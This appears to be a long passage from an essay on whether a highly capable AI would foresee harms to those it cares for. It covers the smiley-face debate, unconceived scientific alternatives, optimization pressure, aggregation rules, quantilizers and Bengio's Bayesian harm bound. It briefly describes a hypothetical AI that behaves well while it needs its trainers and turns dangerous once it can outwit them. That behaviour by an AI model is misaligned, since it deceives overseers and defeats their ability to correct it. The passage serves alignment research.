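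This is a strength of the view, since a single hypothesis that the plan is harmful can save the alien even when the others outweigh it. But the benefit shrinks with the probability of that hypothesis, *p*. When *p* is below 6.4 percent, the answer is worth 103*p* units of utility, so if asking lowers utility by one unit, it is worthwhile only when *p* is above about 1 percent. If the carer has never thought that salt might be fatal, *p* is zero, and so is the value of asking about it. The carer could still ask an open question, such as whether the alien sees anything wrong with the plan, but would think this worthwhile only with a general suspicion that something was missing.

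Demski's point about diminishing returns still applies, because a system cannot value information so much that it would use up a galaxy's resources, or take people apart atom by atom, to learn finer details of their preferences. The overseer may also not know the answer, as when an alien that has never encountered salt sincerely approves of the bath.

Stuart Russell's Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) has worked on a more formal version of learning from the overseer. In its *assistance games*, an AI system tries to satisfy a person's preferences without knowing at the start what they are. *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, describes the hope that a superintelligence directed to do what humans want could work out what that is. According to the essay, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is sceptical because nobody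 knows how to build such a system, and because even someone who could build one would not know how to do it correctly.

Related methods have worked on smaller problems. The essay describes researchers who built a model of helicopter flight with a few unknown parameters and had an AI system infer them from a skilled pilot's flying. The system only had to fill in the numbers because the researchers had already chosen the parameters, and nobody has a comparable list of parameters for everything that people value.

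### Smiley faces

The view that a highly intelligent system would not make such a stupid mistake predates the pet alien example. In 2001 the computer scientist Bill Hibbard proposed building simple machines that learn to recognize happiness in human faces, voices and body language, then hard-wiring the result into more intelligent machines as their basic values. Eliezer Yudkowsky, then at the Singularity Institute, objected in a draft book chapter that a machine with those values might fill the galaxy with microscopic pictures of smiling faces. Hibbard replied that anyone able to build a superintelligence could also build a recognizer of human expressions better than any human, and that tiny smiley faces would certainly not fool it.

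In an email reply headed *Re: Two draft papers*, Yudkowsky (2006) thought that people measure stupidity by distance from what they themselves want, and that a neural network the size of a galaxy, given the same training, could make the same "mistake". He argued that the AI does not inspect its code and send it back if it is wrong, because "The AI *is* the code." While the AI is too weak to make molecular smiley faces, its trainers have no chance to tell it that these do not count. Once it can make them in vast numbers, they outweigh any frowns from the trainers.

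Hibbard (2006) called the scenario inconsistent because it described an AI intelligent enough to rule the world but unable to tell a smiley face from a human being. He pointed out that people largely agree on what counts as a human, and argued that a sufficiently intelligent mind will learn to classify things as people do if its training rewards it for agreeing with them. By then he had given up hard-wired recognition. In a design he published in 2004, one learning process keeps learning to recognize humans and their happiness, and is rewarded when those humans agree with it, while another learns behaviour that makes them happy. He claimed that this design was more likely to be safe, but not that he could prove it would be.

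Yudkowsky set out his reply at more length in the essay *Magical Categories*. He argued that telling two things apart is different from classifying them as someone else would like. Any system can tell a smiley face from a human smile, since the two images differ, but a finite set of labelled examples cannot settle whether both belong in the category "smile". A 256-by-256 black-and-white image has 65,536 pixels, so there are 2^65,536 possible images and 2^(2^65,536) ways to divide them into smiles and non-smiles. A great many of those divisions match on every training example but differ on the molecular smiley.

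The essay illustrates this with a story that Yudkowsky could not trace to a source and that may not be true. Army researchers train a neural network to detect camouflaged tanks, using 50 photographs of tanks among trees and 50 of empty forest. The network correctly classifies another 100 photographs, but it does no better than chance in the Pentagon's own tests. The photographs with tanks had all been taken on cloudy days and the others on sunny days, so the network had learned to recognize the weather.

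Yudkowsky is right that intelligence alone does not determine which category a system's goal refers to. His argument works best against a machine that settles on one category and optimizes it. The 2019 commenter had in mind a machine that keeps many hypotheses about what people value and asks people when those hypotheses conflict. For that machine, the enormous number of categories that fit the examples is partly helpful, because many of them exclude the molecular smiley. Hibbard's point about consensus also helps, since a capable system could predict that people would say no to it.

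The plan may still be unsafe even if the machine gets the category right and classifies every smile exactly as Hibbard does. *Magical Categories* adds that a machine with a perfect concept of a human smile, and the goal of producing as many as possible, would wire people's faces into permanent smiles.

### Knowing and caring

In *Debunking Fallacies in the Theory of AI Motivation*, Richard Loosemore takes Hibbard's side with a more general argument. His main example is a machine whose goal is to make people happy and which decides to put everyone on a dopamine drip, despite everyone's protests. He argues that any machine intelligent enough to do this would know that its own reasoning is fallible. It would know that its concepts have blurred edges, that new evidence can overturn old conclusions, that its probabilities may be wrong, that changes to its reasoning software can have unexpected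 effects, and that it often has to cut a search short. The protests of the entire human race would then be overwhelming evidence that the plan was a mistake.

The machine would go ahead anyway only if it treated its conclusions as beyond question, which Loosemore calls the "Doctrine of Logical Infallibility". He thinks no coherent system could believe this while knowing about its own errors. He argues that a machine that could ignore such evidence about the drip would also have ignored evidence throughout its development, and so would never have become intelligent enough to be a threat. He expects a machine with this flaw to notice it and recommend its own redesign.

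Loosemore blames the scenario on designs that interpret an explicit goal literally. He prefers systems that choose a plan by satisfying many weak constraints at once, and cites the world's roughly seven billion humans as working examples.

In *Is the Doctrine of Logical Infallibility Taken Seriously?*, a discussion of the essay, several readers answered that nobody assumes such a doctrine. The machine in the story listens to the protests, updates its beliefs and fully understands that its programmers did not want the drip. It goes ahead because its goal is a certain state of the brain, whatever the programmers wanted. One reader suggested "goal infallibility" as a better name, and gave the example of a machine whose goal is to do whatever its programmers say will make humans happy. Someone could convince this machine that it had misunderstood its programmers, but not that it should listen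 to the rest of humanity instead.

Rob Bensinger had already made this distinction in a 2013 post, *The genie knows but doesn't care*. A superintelligence would have an accurate picture of what people value, but its own goals need not match that picture. In the comments, he added that better reasoning tends to correct false beliefs but does not in the same way correct behaviour that people happen not to want. Humans finding something silly does not by itself cause a machine to change its goals. Another commenter described a program meant to hit a tennis ball. It calculates the ball's path perfectly, but a wrongly inserted instruction makes it always use the result to move the racket out of the way.

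Loosemore accepted that some planning systems would behave as the scenarios describe, but maintained that they would be too incoherent ever to learn enough to outwit humanity. This seems right for a system that ignores evidence in general, but not for one that only has an unwanted goal. A developing system has reason to correct false beliefs about physics because they hinder almost any project, but it has no such reason to correct a goal of maximizing smiles, which doesn't hinder anything it is trying to do. One comment under Bensinger's post describes how such a flaw could stay hidden. A machine that wants its trainers to press a reward button behaves well while it needs their cooperation, and becomes dangerous once it can outwit them.

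This objection largely does not apply to the pet-alien argument, because the carer wants the alien to flourish and would stop the salt bath if they learned it was fatal. But the argument then applies only to reasoners that already care about the right thing, and it cannot show that a capable machine will be one.

### What counts as capable

Whether a cautious and very capable reasoner that does care would think of the harm depends on what "capable" means. Loosemore and his opponents already disagreed about this. He complained that Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter had replaced the ordinary meaning of "intelligence" with a definition that a single-minded optimizer could satisfy no matter how incoherent it was.

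If "super smart" means never missing a true hypothesis about harm, the conclusion that a super smart carer would think of the harm is true merely by definition. Nobody could establish beforehand that a carer was super smart in this sense, since even a record of brilliant work in biology would not show that it never overlooks a danger. If "super smart" means successful at other tasks, whether capable reasoners think of the harm is an empirical question, and the premise that forming hypotheses is part of intelligence does not settle it.

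The best reason to believe the empirical claim that a capable reasoner would think of the harm is that planning and foreseeing failure use much of the same knowledge. A reason to doubt it is that planners get less practice at foreseeing failure. A planner soon finds out whether its plans achieve their aims, but it learns of a danger it overlooked only when something goes wrong, which is too late if the plan is fatal.

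A commenter under Bensinger's post thought that making oneself safe takes much more intelligence than being dangerous, citing the doctors in Molière's plays who prescribed bloodletting. These doctors meant well and knew how to open a vein, but they weren't skilled enough to see that they were harming their patients. A defender of the pet-alien argument could answer that they were not super smart. That may be true, but giving the same answer to every counterexample is a return to the empty definition.

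To avoid this, we would first have to choose a measure of capability. We could rank reasoners by their success at science or planning, show them past plans whose outcomes they do not know, and count how often they name what actually went wrong. Listing many dangers would not be enough. A carer who worries that the salt bath might be too cold, and warms the water, has imagined a failure and guarded against it, but the salt still kills the alien.

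## The view that capability gives no such assurance

Science comes close to providing such a test, because we can tell who was a great scientist without assuming that they thought of everything, and historians can check what they overlooked. That record supports one of three arguments that even a very capable reasoner may miss the hypothesis under which its plan is harmful. Another is that a hard search tends to turn up plans whose harm the planner cannot see. The third is that anyone who checks a plan with the planner's own concepts has the same blind spots.

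### Theories nobody had thought of

Scientists often rely on *inference to the best explanation*, in which they rank the explanations they can think of by how well they account for the evidence and conclude that the best one is probably true. In 1989 the philosopher Bas van Fraassen objected that this may only pick the best of a bad lot, because nobody can rank a theory that nobody has proposed. Ladyman, Douven and colleagues, including van Fraassen, add in *A Defence of van Fraassen's Critique of Abductive Inference* (1997) that even if the best of all possible explanations were always true, people can choose only among those they have come up with. They would therefore still need a weaker form of realizability, the assumption that the true explanation is probably among them.

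The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory* traces this worry back past van Fraassen to John Stuart Mill, who thought that two conflicting hypotheses may both fit the facts while a thousand others go unnoticed because "our minds are unfitted to conceive" them. Kyle Stanford, the philosopher who wrote the entry, has tried to show that the worry is more than a bare possibility.

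Stanford sets aside rival theories that make all the same predictions. Newton's physics, for example, predicts the same observations whether the whole universe is at rest or drifting at a constant speed. Such rivals are no danger to a pet either, since they make the same prediction as the carer's theory about whether the alien dies. The dangerous rivals fit the evidence so far but make different predictions about what comes next. Stanford argues that scientists have repeatedly failed to think of such rivals. While Aristotle's mechanics was dominant, the available evidence also supported Descartes's mechanics, which nobody had yet conceived. The same was later true of Newton's mechanics while Descartes's was dominant, and of today's while Newton's was. He infers that there are probably unconceived alternatives to our best current theories too.

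### Darwin's gemmules

Stanford (2006), in *Darwin's Pangenesis and the Problem of Unconceived Alternatives*, discusses pangenesis, Charles Darwin's theory of heredity. Novick and Scholl re-examine the case in *Presume It Not*. Darwin supposed that every cell in the body throws off tiny particles, called gemmules, which circulate and multiply by dividing. The gemmules collect in the reproductive cells and pass to the offspring, where they lie dormant until they direct its growth.

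The theory explained a lot. In this theory, children resemble their parents because they grow from gemmules that the parents' bodies produced. A change to a parent's body can be inherited, as Darwin believed, because the changed part sheds changed gemmules. Some animals regrow a lost limb because gemmules gather at the wound, and a grandparent's features can reappear because gemmules may stay dormant for generations.

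In pangenesis, the parent's body shapes the child's. Darwin did not see that both might have a common cause, a hereditary material that shapes the parent and is passed on to shape the child, as in modern genetics. Novick and Scholl say that common-cause theories could explain as much as pangenesis, yet Darwin did not recognize them as serious contenders even when Francis Galton presented one to him. Darwin called pangenesis provisional in public, but in 1868 he wrote privately to the botanist Joseph Hooker that if it was stillborn, he felt sure it would one day reappear under another name.

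*Some Difficulties for the Problem of Unconceived Alternatives* (Ruhmkorff, 2011) summarizes Stanford's account of possibilities that Galton and the biologist August Weismann also missed. Galton did not consider that the effect of one hereditary unit might depend on others, and Weismann did not conceive of a way for specialized cells to keep a complete copy of the organism's hereditary information.

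These cases make it hard to dismiss every failure by saying that the reasoner wasn't very intelligent. Darwin was very intelligent by any ordinary measure, yet he missed a new way of thinking about heredity. The carer only needs to consider that salt might be poisonous. The history of science is therefore a better guide to dangers that depend on an unknown mechanism than to dangers that a cautious person could describe in everyday words.

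### What the critics say

Philip Kitcher, another philosopher of science, bluntly tells those who worry about unknown rival theories to produce one, and scientists will then consider whether it threatens their theory. This is a sensible policy for deciding what to believe, since a physicist can usually wait for a rival to appear. It works less well for the carer, who may learn of the rival theory only when the alien dies.

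Ruhmkorff objects that Stanford's sample is biased. Stanford examines in detail only theories that scientists later replaced. If scientists are better at comparing theories than at inventing them, they would usually have adopted the better theory at once had they thought of it. So almost any discarded theory will turn out to have had an unconceived rival, and this would be true even if today's theories had none. Ruhmkorff compares Stanford's inference to reasoning that since people don't reliably notice tigers, there are probably always tigers.

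This is a strong objection to Stanford's conclusion about current science, but it matters less for the pet alien. The claim about the carer is only that a capable reasoner will see a tiger if there is one. Ruhmkorff grants, for the sake of argument, that individual scientists are unlikely to notice a plausible alternative when one exists. The historical cases show that brilliant people can miss a true hypothesis for years, but because the sample is a collection of failures, we can't use it to estimate how often that happens.

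Patrick Forber and Peter Godfrey-Smith reply that a scientific community can be much better at finding alternatives than any of its members. The rivals that Darwin, Galton and Weismann missed were found fairly soon by historical standards, and science today is far larger and better connected. Stanford had already answered that the space of serious alternatives may have no clear bounds, so nobody could be confident of having exhausted it. His *Unconceived alternatives and conservatism in science* (2015) argues that modern science is more vulnerable to missing alternatives than the science of Darwin's day, because professionals depend on their colleagues for jobs, publication and grants, while wealthy amateurs could pursue whatever ideas they liked.

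Stanford cites a 1977 study in which referees gave higher ratings to papers that agreed with their own presumed views. In another, from 2000, reviewers rated invented studies of conventional treatments above studies of unorthodox treatments with equally strong evidence. These experiments show prejudice against unusual ideas that someone has already proposed, which is not quite the same as failing to think of them. He also notes Kevin Zollman's work on idealized scientific communities. When their members share more information, they agree faster but are more likely to settle too early on a mistaken view, so adding more reasoners helps less if they all start thinking alike.

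A community that eventually finds every alternative may still find the important one too late. A later generation could correct Darwin's theory of heredity, but the alien will be harmed if nobody realizes before tonight's bath that the bath is dangerous to it.

Novick and Scholl defend science differently, accepting that the best available explanation is often wrong but saying that biologists have long known this. Darwin's contemporaries were generally unwilling to accept pangenesis. The critic George Henry Lewes granted that it grouped the facts better than any earlier attempt, but complained that all its elements were inferred. The Italian botanist Federico Delpino counted four unknowns, including whether gemmules existed at all and whether they could multiply. Both wanted Darwin to show that gemmules existed and could do what he claimed, using evidence other than the facts they were meant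 to explain. Novick and Scholl call this standard the *vera causa* ideal, from the Latin for "true cause".

These critics avoided Darwin's mistake without thinking of modern genetics. The carer could likewise refuse to treat "the alien likes salt" as grounds for action when it is merely the best idea so far. But even if the carer proved that salt delights the alien, the salt might still kill it an hour later, because evidence that a cause has one effect does not rule out others.

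Davey (2024), in *There Are No Bad Lots, Only Bad Formulations*, proposes repairing the rule of inference by requiring a reasoner to have certain justified beliefs about all the easily available explanations before drawing a conclusion. Davey accepts that this allows such inferences only relatively late in an inquiry. The rule would protect a carer who had patiently studied the alien for years, but it would not allow a carer with a new idea and little knowledge to proceed.

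### How search finds hidden harm

The historical argument would apply even to a planner that chose its plans at random. Searching for the best plan can make the problem much worse.

Suppose a planner compares 10,000 plans, and 100 of them carry a serious harm that its hypothesis set cannot express, so the harm does not affect their scores. If the planner picks a plan at random, the risk of harm is 1 percent. If 10 of the 20 highest-scoring plans are harmful and the planner picks one of those 20 at random, the risk is 50 percent, although its knowledge of the world is the same in both cases.

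Bayes' rule gives the same answer. A harmful plan has a 10 in 100 chance of being in the top 20, while a harmless one has a 10 in 9,900 chance, or about one in a thousand. Being in the top 20 therefore multiplies the odds that a plan is harmful by 99, from 1:99 to 1:1. The planner cannot make this calculation itself, because it does not know which plans are harmful.

Harmful plans do not have to look better on average for this to happen. Suppose the scores of both kinds of plan follow bell curves with the same average, but the scores of the harmful plans are spread about 2.4 times as widely. That is enough to put about ten of them in the top 20. The risk then rises with optimization pressure as follows:

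| The planner picks from | Approximate risk of hidden harm |
|---|---|
| All 10,000 plans | 1% |
| The top 1,000 | 3% |
| The top 100 | 16% |
| The top 20 | 50% |
| The highest-scoring plan alone | 99% |

If the two kinds of plan had equally spread scores, the risk would be 1 percent in every row. So the argument needs a reason to expect extreme scores to be more common among plans with hidden harm.

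Demski gives an argument for this view in the discussion under *Does Bayes Beat Goodhart?*. The hypotheses that fit the evidence differ mostly in how they score unfamiliar plans, so the scores of those plans vary more widely. There are also many more unfamiliar plans. Unless a familiar plan has the highest possible score, a hard search is therefore likely to find a higher-scoring plan among the unfamiliar ones. The planner's hypotheses are also least likely to include what matters about those plans.

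A planner may also use up anything missing from its model, because the loss doesn't lower the plan's score. Suppose the alien loves scented oil, and the carer doesn't know that it breathes through its skin. Each extra spoonful of oil raises the plan's score but blocks more of the skin, so the highest-scoring bath suffocates the alien. *Extinction Risks from AI* (Kovarik, van Merwijk and Mattsson, 2024) cites a formal version of this idea by Simon Zhuang and Dylan Hadfield-Menell. If an AI system's goal leaves out some things people care about, using resources as effectively as possible for that goal can be catastrophic.

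These are good reasons to expect a link between high scores and hidden harm, but they do not show how strong that link is. Demski himself notes that nobody can say how likely the best-looking option is to be terrible without assuming something about what highly optimized plans are like. The spread of 2.4 in the example is such an assumption.

Yudkowsky uses the term *unforeseen maximum* for a closely related problem, in which designers give a system a goal with one way of achieving it in mind, but a way they never considered scores highest. Molecular smiley faces are an example. A machine that makes them may know exactly what it is doing, and only its designers are surprised, whereas in the selection argument the planner is surprised as well. Making the planner more knowledgeable could help it foresee the outcome, but would not by itself help the designers do so.

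### The same concepts twice

Having someone else check the plan helps only if the checker notices dangers the planner overlooked. Suppose the planner and the checker each overlook one danger in ten. If their mistakes are independent, both overlook only one danger in a hundred. But if the checker thinks in the same concepts and overlooks exactly the same dangers, one in ten still gets through. The same applies to a planner that checks its own work.

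Kovarik and colleagues show how a model can be too simple to reveal a danger. In their example, Alice has built a rocket and is sure it will land on the Moon. Bob objects that the rocket is pointing at where the Moon is now, and that the Moon will have moved before the rocket arrives. They agree to settle the matter with a formal model. If the Moon stands still in the model, the model will predict a hit however carefully Alice does the calculation. A better model might include the Moon's movement but leave out its diameter. That omission is less obvious, but it also makes it impossible to tell whether the rocket will miss.

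Kovarik and colleagues examine the hypothesis that almost any goal, pursued to the extreme, would lead to human extinction. They take no position on whether it is true, but ask what properties a model must have to be useful for evaluating a common argument for it. The model must not treat concepts like "harm" as basic, because giving an agent two actions labelled "help" and "harm" does not explain how harm arises. It must allow almost anything to be changed or taken apart, and it must include outcomes that represent extinction. It must also give the agent at least one way to get around restrictions, such as other agents to act through, the ability to copy itself, or effects that its designer did not know about.

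Each requirement makes the model harder to analyse. Kovarik and colleagues would also like experts to be able to find strategies and prove them near-optimal, which is possible for some simple problems and some forms of poker. It isn't possible for any of the examples they use to compare their requirements. They conclude that the danger, if it exists, may be invisible to current scientific methods. Their examples can't establish that much, and they acknowledge that researchers might make progress by studying parts of the problem separately.

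Their argument concerns researchers' models, but it applies equally to a planner that tests its plans by simulating them. Suppose the carer's model describes a bath by its temperature, depth and length, and treats salt as a flavouring. The carer can simulate every bath the model can describe and find none that kills the alien. A checker that uses the same model with a thousand times the computing power will reach the same conclusion faster.

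However, reasoners can combine the concepts they start with to describe new things, and sometimes they invent new concepts, as biologists did after Darwin. The carer could also ask what the model leaves out. The rocket example suggests a method: take an argument that the plan will fail, work out what a model would need to test it, and add whatever is missing. But because this method starts from Bob's objection, it helps Alice improve her model after someone has suggested that the Moon might move, and helps her much less to think of that possibility herself.

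### Describing a bad world

Armstrong argued that there cannot be an "indescribable hellworld", a world that is terrible in a way nobody could ever describe to us. If he is right, every terrible outcome has some description that would let us see what was wrong with it, which limits how bad the problem of shared concepts can be.

A reasoner may be able to describe a harmful outcome and still not think of it in time. Anyone can check the factors of a large number by multiplying them, but finding them may be too hard for even the fastest computers. Similarly, a carer may never think of the sentence "Salt kills the alien", even though it is only four words long and the carer may recognize the danger immediately on reading it.

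Armstrong's claim also concerns outcomes, while a planner has to represent its uncertainty before it acts. He acknowledged this gap in a passage that *Does Bayes Beat Goodhart?* quotes, saying he thought that human uncertainty too unimaginable to include in a machine's model was far more likely to exist than an indescribable hellworld.

A comment on the same post, again arguing Armstrong's side, suggests that we may not have to imagine every future problem in advance if we can define something that recognizes problems when they come up. This would help with a gradual harm, such as a rash that spreads over several baths, because the carer could stop, but not with a harm that is complete by the time anyone can recognize it.

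### Which search improves faster

The best reply to all three arguments is that a more capable reasoner searches better for hypotheses as well as for plans. The question is then which of the two searches improves faster. For a single plan, the risk is roughly a product:

risk = (chance that the chosen plan hides a harm) × (chance that the reasoner fails to find it)

Suppose a weak planner chooses almost at random, so that 1 percent of its choices have a hidden harm, and it overlooks half of those harms. Its risk of an overlooked harm is 0.5 percent. A stronger planner picks from the top 20 in the example above, so half its choices have a hidden harm, but it overlooks only a tenth of those harms. Its risk is 5 percent, ten times that of the weak planner, even though it is five times less likely to overlook a harm. To be as safe as the weak planner, it would have to overlook only one harm in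 a hundred.

But the chance that a plan hides a harm cannot rise above 100 percent, while the chance of overlooking the harm could keep falling. A planner that always takes the highest-scoring plan has a 99 percent chance of choosing a harmful one. If it overlooks only one harm in a thousand, its risk is about 0.1 percent, lower than the weak planner's. Greater capability could therefore make a planner more dangerous at first and safer later.

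Whether it ever becomes safer depends on the problem of shared concepts. If the reasoner cannot formulate 2 percent of harms, the risk from its highest-scoring plan stays at about 2 percent, four times the weak planner's risk, however well it searches for the other harms. A defender of capability has to believe that this share shrinks towards zero as reasoners improve. The history of science partly supports that belief, because scientists did eventually think of the alternatives that Darwin, Galton and Weismann had missed. It gives less reason to think that the share shrinks quickly enough, especially since planners get more practice at making plans succeed than at foreseeing how they fail.

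The carer can also partly choose how to balance the two searches. A very capable carer could consider ten treats instead of 10,000 and spend the rest of the evening trying to imagine how each might go wrong. With the same spread of scores as before, the best-looking of ten randomly chosen treats would have a hidden harm only about 3 percent of the time, even before the carer looked for one.

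## The view that thinking of the harm is not enough

In reply to the pet-alien argument, Demski argued that a carer may think of ways a bath could kill the alien but must still decide what to do about them. If the other hypotheses outweigh the harm hypothesis, the alien dies anyway.

### How the other hypotheses win

Suppose the carer has four hypotheses about salt water: it soothes the alien's skin (50 percent), it tastes good to the alien (30 percent), it helps the alien float (15 percent), or it kills the alien (5 percent). The salt bath is worth 10 if any of the first three is true, and their combined probability is 95 percent. As before, the salt bath has an expected value of 4.5, compared with 3 for the alternative. The alternative would be better only if the probability of death were above 7/110, or about 6.4 percent.

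"Voting" is a loose description, because the stakes count as well as the probabilities. If the carer rated the alien's death at anything worse than −130, instead of −100, a probability of 5 percent would be enough to rule out the salt. The stakes can also work against the alien. If a treat is worth G when it is harmless, the carer will give it unless the probability of death is above (G − 3)/(G + 100):

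| Value of the treat if harmless | Probability of death needed to stop the carer |
|---|---|
| 10 | 6.4% |
| 50 | 31% |
| 200 | 66% |
| 1,000 | 91% |

Demski's worry about powerful search corresponds to moving down this table, because such a search can find scores high enough to outweigh a large risk. He also expected highly optimized plans to sacrifice what matters under one hypothesis to do better under another. A search might happen to find a plan that is better under every hypothesis, but an ordinary maximizer is not instructed to look for one.

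His rough answer was that the true hypothesis needs a probability of more than one half. Suppose each plan gets a score from 0 to 1 under each hypothesis, and the true hypothesis has probability *w*. A plan that scores 0 under the true hypothesis and 1 under all the others has an expected score of 1 − *w*, while a plan with the reverse scores has an expected score of *w*. If *w* is below one half, the plan that is worthless under the true hypothesis scores higher.

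If the true hypothesis has a weight *w* above one half, and some available plan is perfect under it, the winning plan can't be worthless. The perfect plan scores at least *w*, so the winning plan must too, which means its true value is at least (2*w* − 1)/*w*. This minimum is one third when *w* is 0.6 and about 0.89 when *w* is 0.9.

This is a worst case. Demski pointed out that plausible hypotheses usually overlap a good deal because they all had to fit the same evidence, so it is hard to satisfy most of them while completely failing another. But they overlap most on familiar plans. The carer's four hypotheses agree about fresh water but not about salt, and the alien needs them to agree about salt.

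### Other ways to combine the hypotheses

The carer doesn't have to average. An *aggregation rule* turns the verdicts of several hypotheses into one decision, and different rules give different answers with the same probabilities:

| Rule | Ordinary bath | Salt bath | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted average | 3 | 4.5 | Salt |
| Weighted product, on a scale from 0 to 1 | 0.94 | 0 | Ordinary |
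| Worst case among hypotheses with at least 1% | 3 | −100 | Ordinary |
| Worst case among hypotheses with at least 10% | 3 | 10 | Salt |
| Limit of 1% on the probability of death | 0% | 5% | Ordinary |

For the weighted product, the carer rescales the utilities so that death is 0 and the best treat is 1, which puts the ordinary bath at about 0.94. The carer then raises an option's score under each hypothesis to the power of that hypothesis's probability and multiplies the results. The salt bath gets 1^0.95 × 0^0.05 = 0. Demski mentioned this rule to show that decision theory doesn't make outvoting unavoidable, though he expected the rule to have its own problems.

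One problem is that a single zero reduces a plan's whole score to zero, however improbable the hypothesis behind it. Since harm hypotheses are easy to invent, the carer might find that every bath scores zero. Scoring death at 0.01 instead avoids this, and the fatal hypothesis then needs a probability of about 1.4 percent to rule out the salt bath. So how cautious the rule is depends largely on the choice of zero point. The worst-case rule has a similar weakness, since its result depends on which hypotheses the carer counts as plausible.

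The pet-alien commenter suggested forbidding any plan with at least a 5 percent chance of falling below some level of utility, a rule like the last one in the table. The commenter thought it inelegant because both numbers are arbitrary. In this example, the rule would only just save the alien. It still adds probabilities across all hypotheses, but it doesn't let the pleasure of a salt bath make up for the risk of death. Much of the trouble with outvoting therefore comes from trading harm against benefit, and a carer can stop doing that without giving up averaging.

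Another participant in the discussion brought up Nick Bostrom's idea of a parliament, in which each hypothesis has delegates in proportion to its probability and the delegates bargain. The delegates for the fatal hypothesis could give up their say over temperature and scent in return for a ban on salt. Whether they would succeed depends on how much the other delegates care about salt.

### Armstrong's defence of averaging

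Armstrong argued in another post that acting entirely on one hypothesis is sometimes right. He describes a robot that can move between a left and a right square. On one hypothesis, it earns a point for every turn it spends on the left, and on the other, it earns a point for every turn on the right. The robot gives these hypotheses probabilities of 50.1 and 49.9 percent and cannot learn more. It maximizes expected reward by going left and staying there forever.

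Armstrong points out that someone who cared only about the right square would have agreed to the policy beforehand, even though it looks unfair to the right-hand hypothesis. They would not have known which hypothesis would turn out more probable, so they would have preferred an even chance of getting everything to a compromise in which the robot wastes turns going back and forth.

Armstrong thinks people dislike such outcomes because the things they value have diminishing returns. For example, a universe with twice as much friendship and no fun is worse than one with both. A robot that slightly discounts the future will keep returning to both squares if the reward for another turn on a square falls slowly as the robot spends more turns there. This is true even if one hypothesis is much more probable than the other.

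The robot's choice also depends on which compromises are available. Armstrong adds a square that is worth 0.7 points a turn on the first hypothesis and 0.5 on the second. Its expected value is about 0.6, compared with 0.501 for the left square, so the robot chooses the new square, which does fairly well on both hypotheses. If the new square is worth 1.5 on the first hypothesis and −0.1 on the second, its expected value is about 0.7, and the robot chooses it even though it is actively bad on the second hypothesis.

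Diminishing returns would limit the effect of more attractive treats. If no treat could be worth more than 20, a 15 percent probability of death would always be enough to stop the carer. But diminishing returns don't change the original example, where the salt bath is worth only 10 and the carer still chooses it. There is also no obvious compromise, since half as much salt may kill the alien too.

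Armstrong's defence also requires that the true values be in the hypothesis set, that their probability not be too low, and that the hypotheses score plans on comparable scales. Otherwise the system will favour whichever values are easiest to satisfy. He thinks the probability condition is the hardest to meet. A prior that favours simplicity tends to give complicated human values less weight than crude substitutes for them.

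### Choosing at random among good plans

A designer can also limit how hard the system searches, instead of changing how the hypotheses combine. Jessica Taylor proposed the *quantilizer*, which starts with a base distribution of plans, such as those people ordinarily use, ranks them by estimated value, and picks at random from the top fraction *q*. A smaller *q* makes the system optimize harder.

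If a fraction ε of the base plans hide a serious harm, the quantilizer's risk is at most ε/*q*, because at worst all the harmful plans are in the top group. If 1 percent of the 10,000 plans from before hide a harm, picking from the top tenth has a risk of at most 10 percent. For the top 20 plans, the formula gives a bound of 500 percent, which offers no protection. If only one base plan in 100,000 hid a harm, the risk from the same top fraction would be at most 0.5 percent.

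The guarantee therefore depends on the base distribution and does not require the quantilizer to identify harmful plans. The pet-alien commenter objected that most of the top-scoring plans could still be unfamiliar. Demski replied that the base distribution should consist mainly of familiar plans. A carer who picked from the better half of the baths that experienced keepers give would rarely or never use salt.

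The *AISC team report* gives a reason for holding back in this way. An agent with ideal beliefs about its goals should simply maximize expected utility. A real agent has only an estimate of those beliefs, so the expected utility it calculates is itself a proxy, and maximizing it brings back Goodhart's law at a second level. The agent could try to model the errors in its estimate, but that model would have errors too. The team doubted that adding further levels of modeling would help.

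### A bound on harm

Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, and his colleagues turned the worst-case rule into a theorem in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen et al., 2024). They imagine a committee of wise people whose theories all fit the evidence. One member has the true theory, but nobody knows which. If the committee averages its members' estimates of the risk, the others may outweigh the member who is right, but if it adopts the highest estimate, it cannot underestimate the risk.

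Real theories are not equally plausible, so the method needs a cut-off, α. The system ranks its hypotheses by posterior probability and adds up the probabilities from the top. It keeps a hypothesis if its probability is at least a fraction α of the running total up to and including that hypothesis. With the carer's hypotheses at 50, 30, 15 and 5 percent, these fractions are 1, 0.375, about 0.158 and 0.05. A cut-off of 0.1 drops the fatal hypothesis, and a cut-off of 0.04 keeps it.

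Misleading evidence could still push the true hypothesis below the cut-off. To limit the chance of this, Bengio and his co-authors use the fact that the inverse of the true hypothesis's posterior probability never rises on average. Suppose a coin is fair, but a reasoner gives that only a 5 percent probability and gives 95 percent to the coin landing heads 60 percent of the time. The inverse starts at 20. It rises to 23.8 if the coin lands heads and falls to 16.2 if it lands tails, for an average of 20.

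A quantity like this is unlikely to ever become very large. Bengio and his co-authors compare it to the price of a share. If the price had more than a 10 percent chance of ever reaching 200, someone could buy at 20, sell at 200 and make money on average, which is impossible if the price never rises on average. So there is at least a 90 percent chance that the inverse stays below 200, which means the probability of the true hypothesis stays above 0.5 percent.

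In general, let δ be the accepted chance that the method fails. With probability at least 1 − δ, the posterior probability of the true hypothesis never falls below δ times its prior. The true hypothesis therefore always stays in the set if:

α < δ × (prior probability of the true hypothesis)

The highest risk estimate in the set is then at least as high as the true risk for every plan at every time. With a prior of 5 percent and δ = 0.1, α must be below 0.005. With a prior of zero, α would have to be below zero, so no cut-off works.

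This low cut-off still leaves a finite number of hypotheses to consider. If the leading hypothesis has half the probability, a cut-off of 0.005 keeps at most 139. But finding them may be difficult, and Bengio and colleagues note that approximating this set is much harder than approximating the posterior alone.

They also prove a simpler result for independent observations from a fixed source. After enough data, the system can multiply each hypothesis's probability by the risk it predicts and use the risk from the hypothesis with the highest product. Unlike the theorem with the cut-off, this version assumes that all the hypotheses predict different observations. The carer's hypotheses don't, because they agree about every fresh-water bath.

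The theorem requires one hypothesis to be true as a whole. The cruder theory was right about salt but predicted the alien's moods less well than its rival, so its probability fell from one half to less than 0.3 percent after 50 baths. With δ = 0.1, a cut-off of 0.04 would satisfy the condition if the cruder theory were true, but the theory would have fallen below that cut-off long before the 50th bath. The theorem does not protect the carer here, because neither theory is entirely true.

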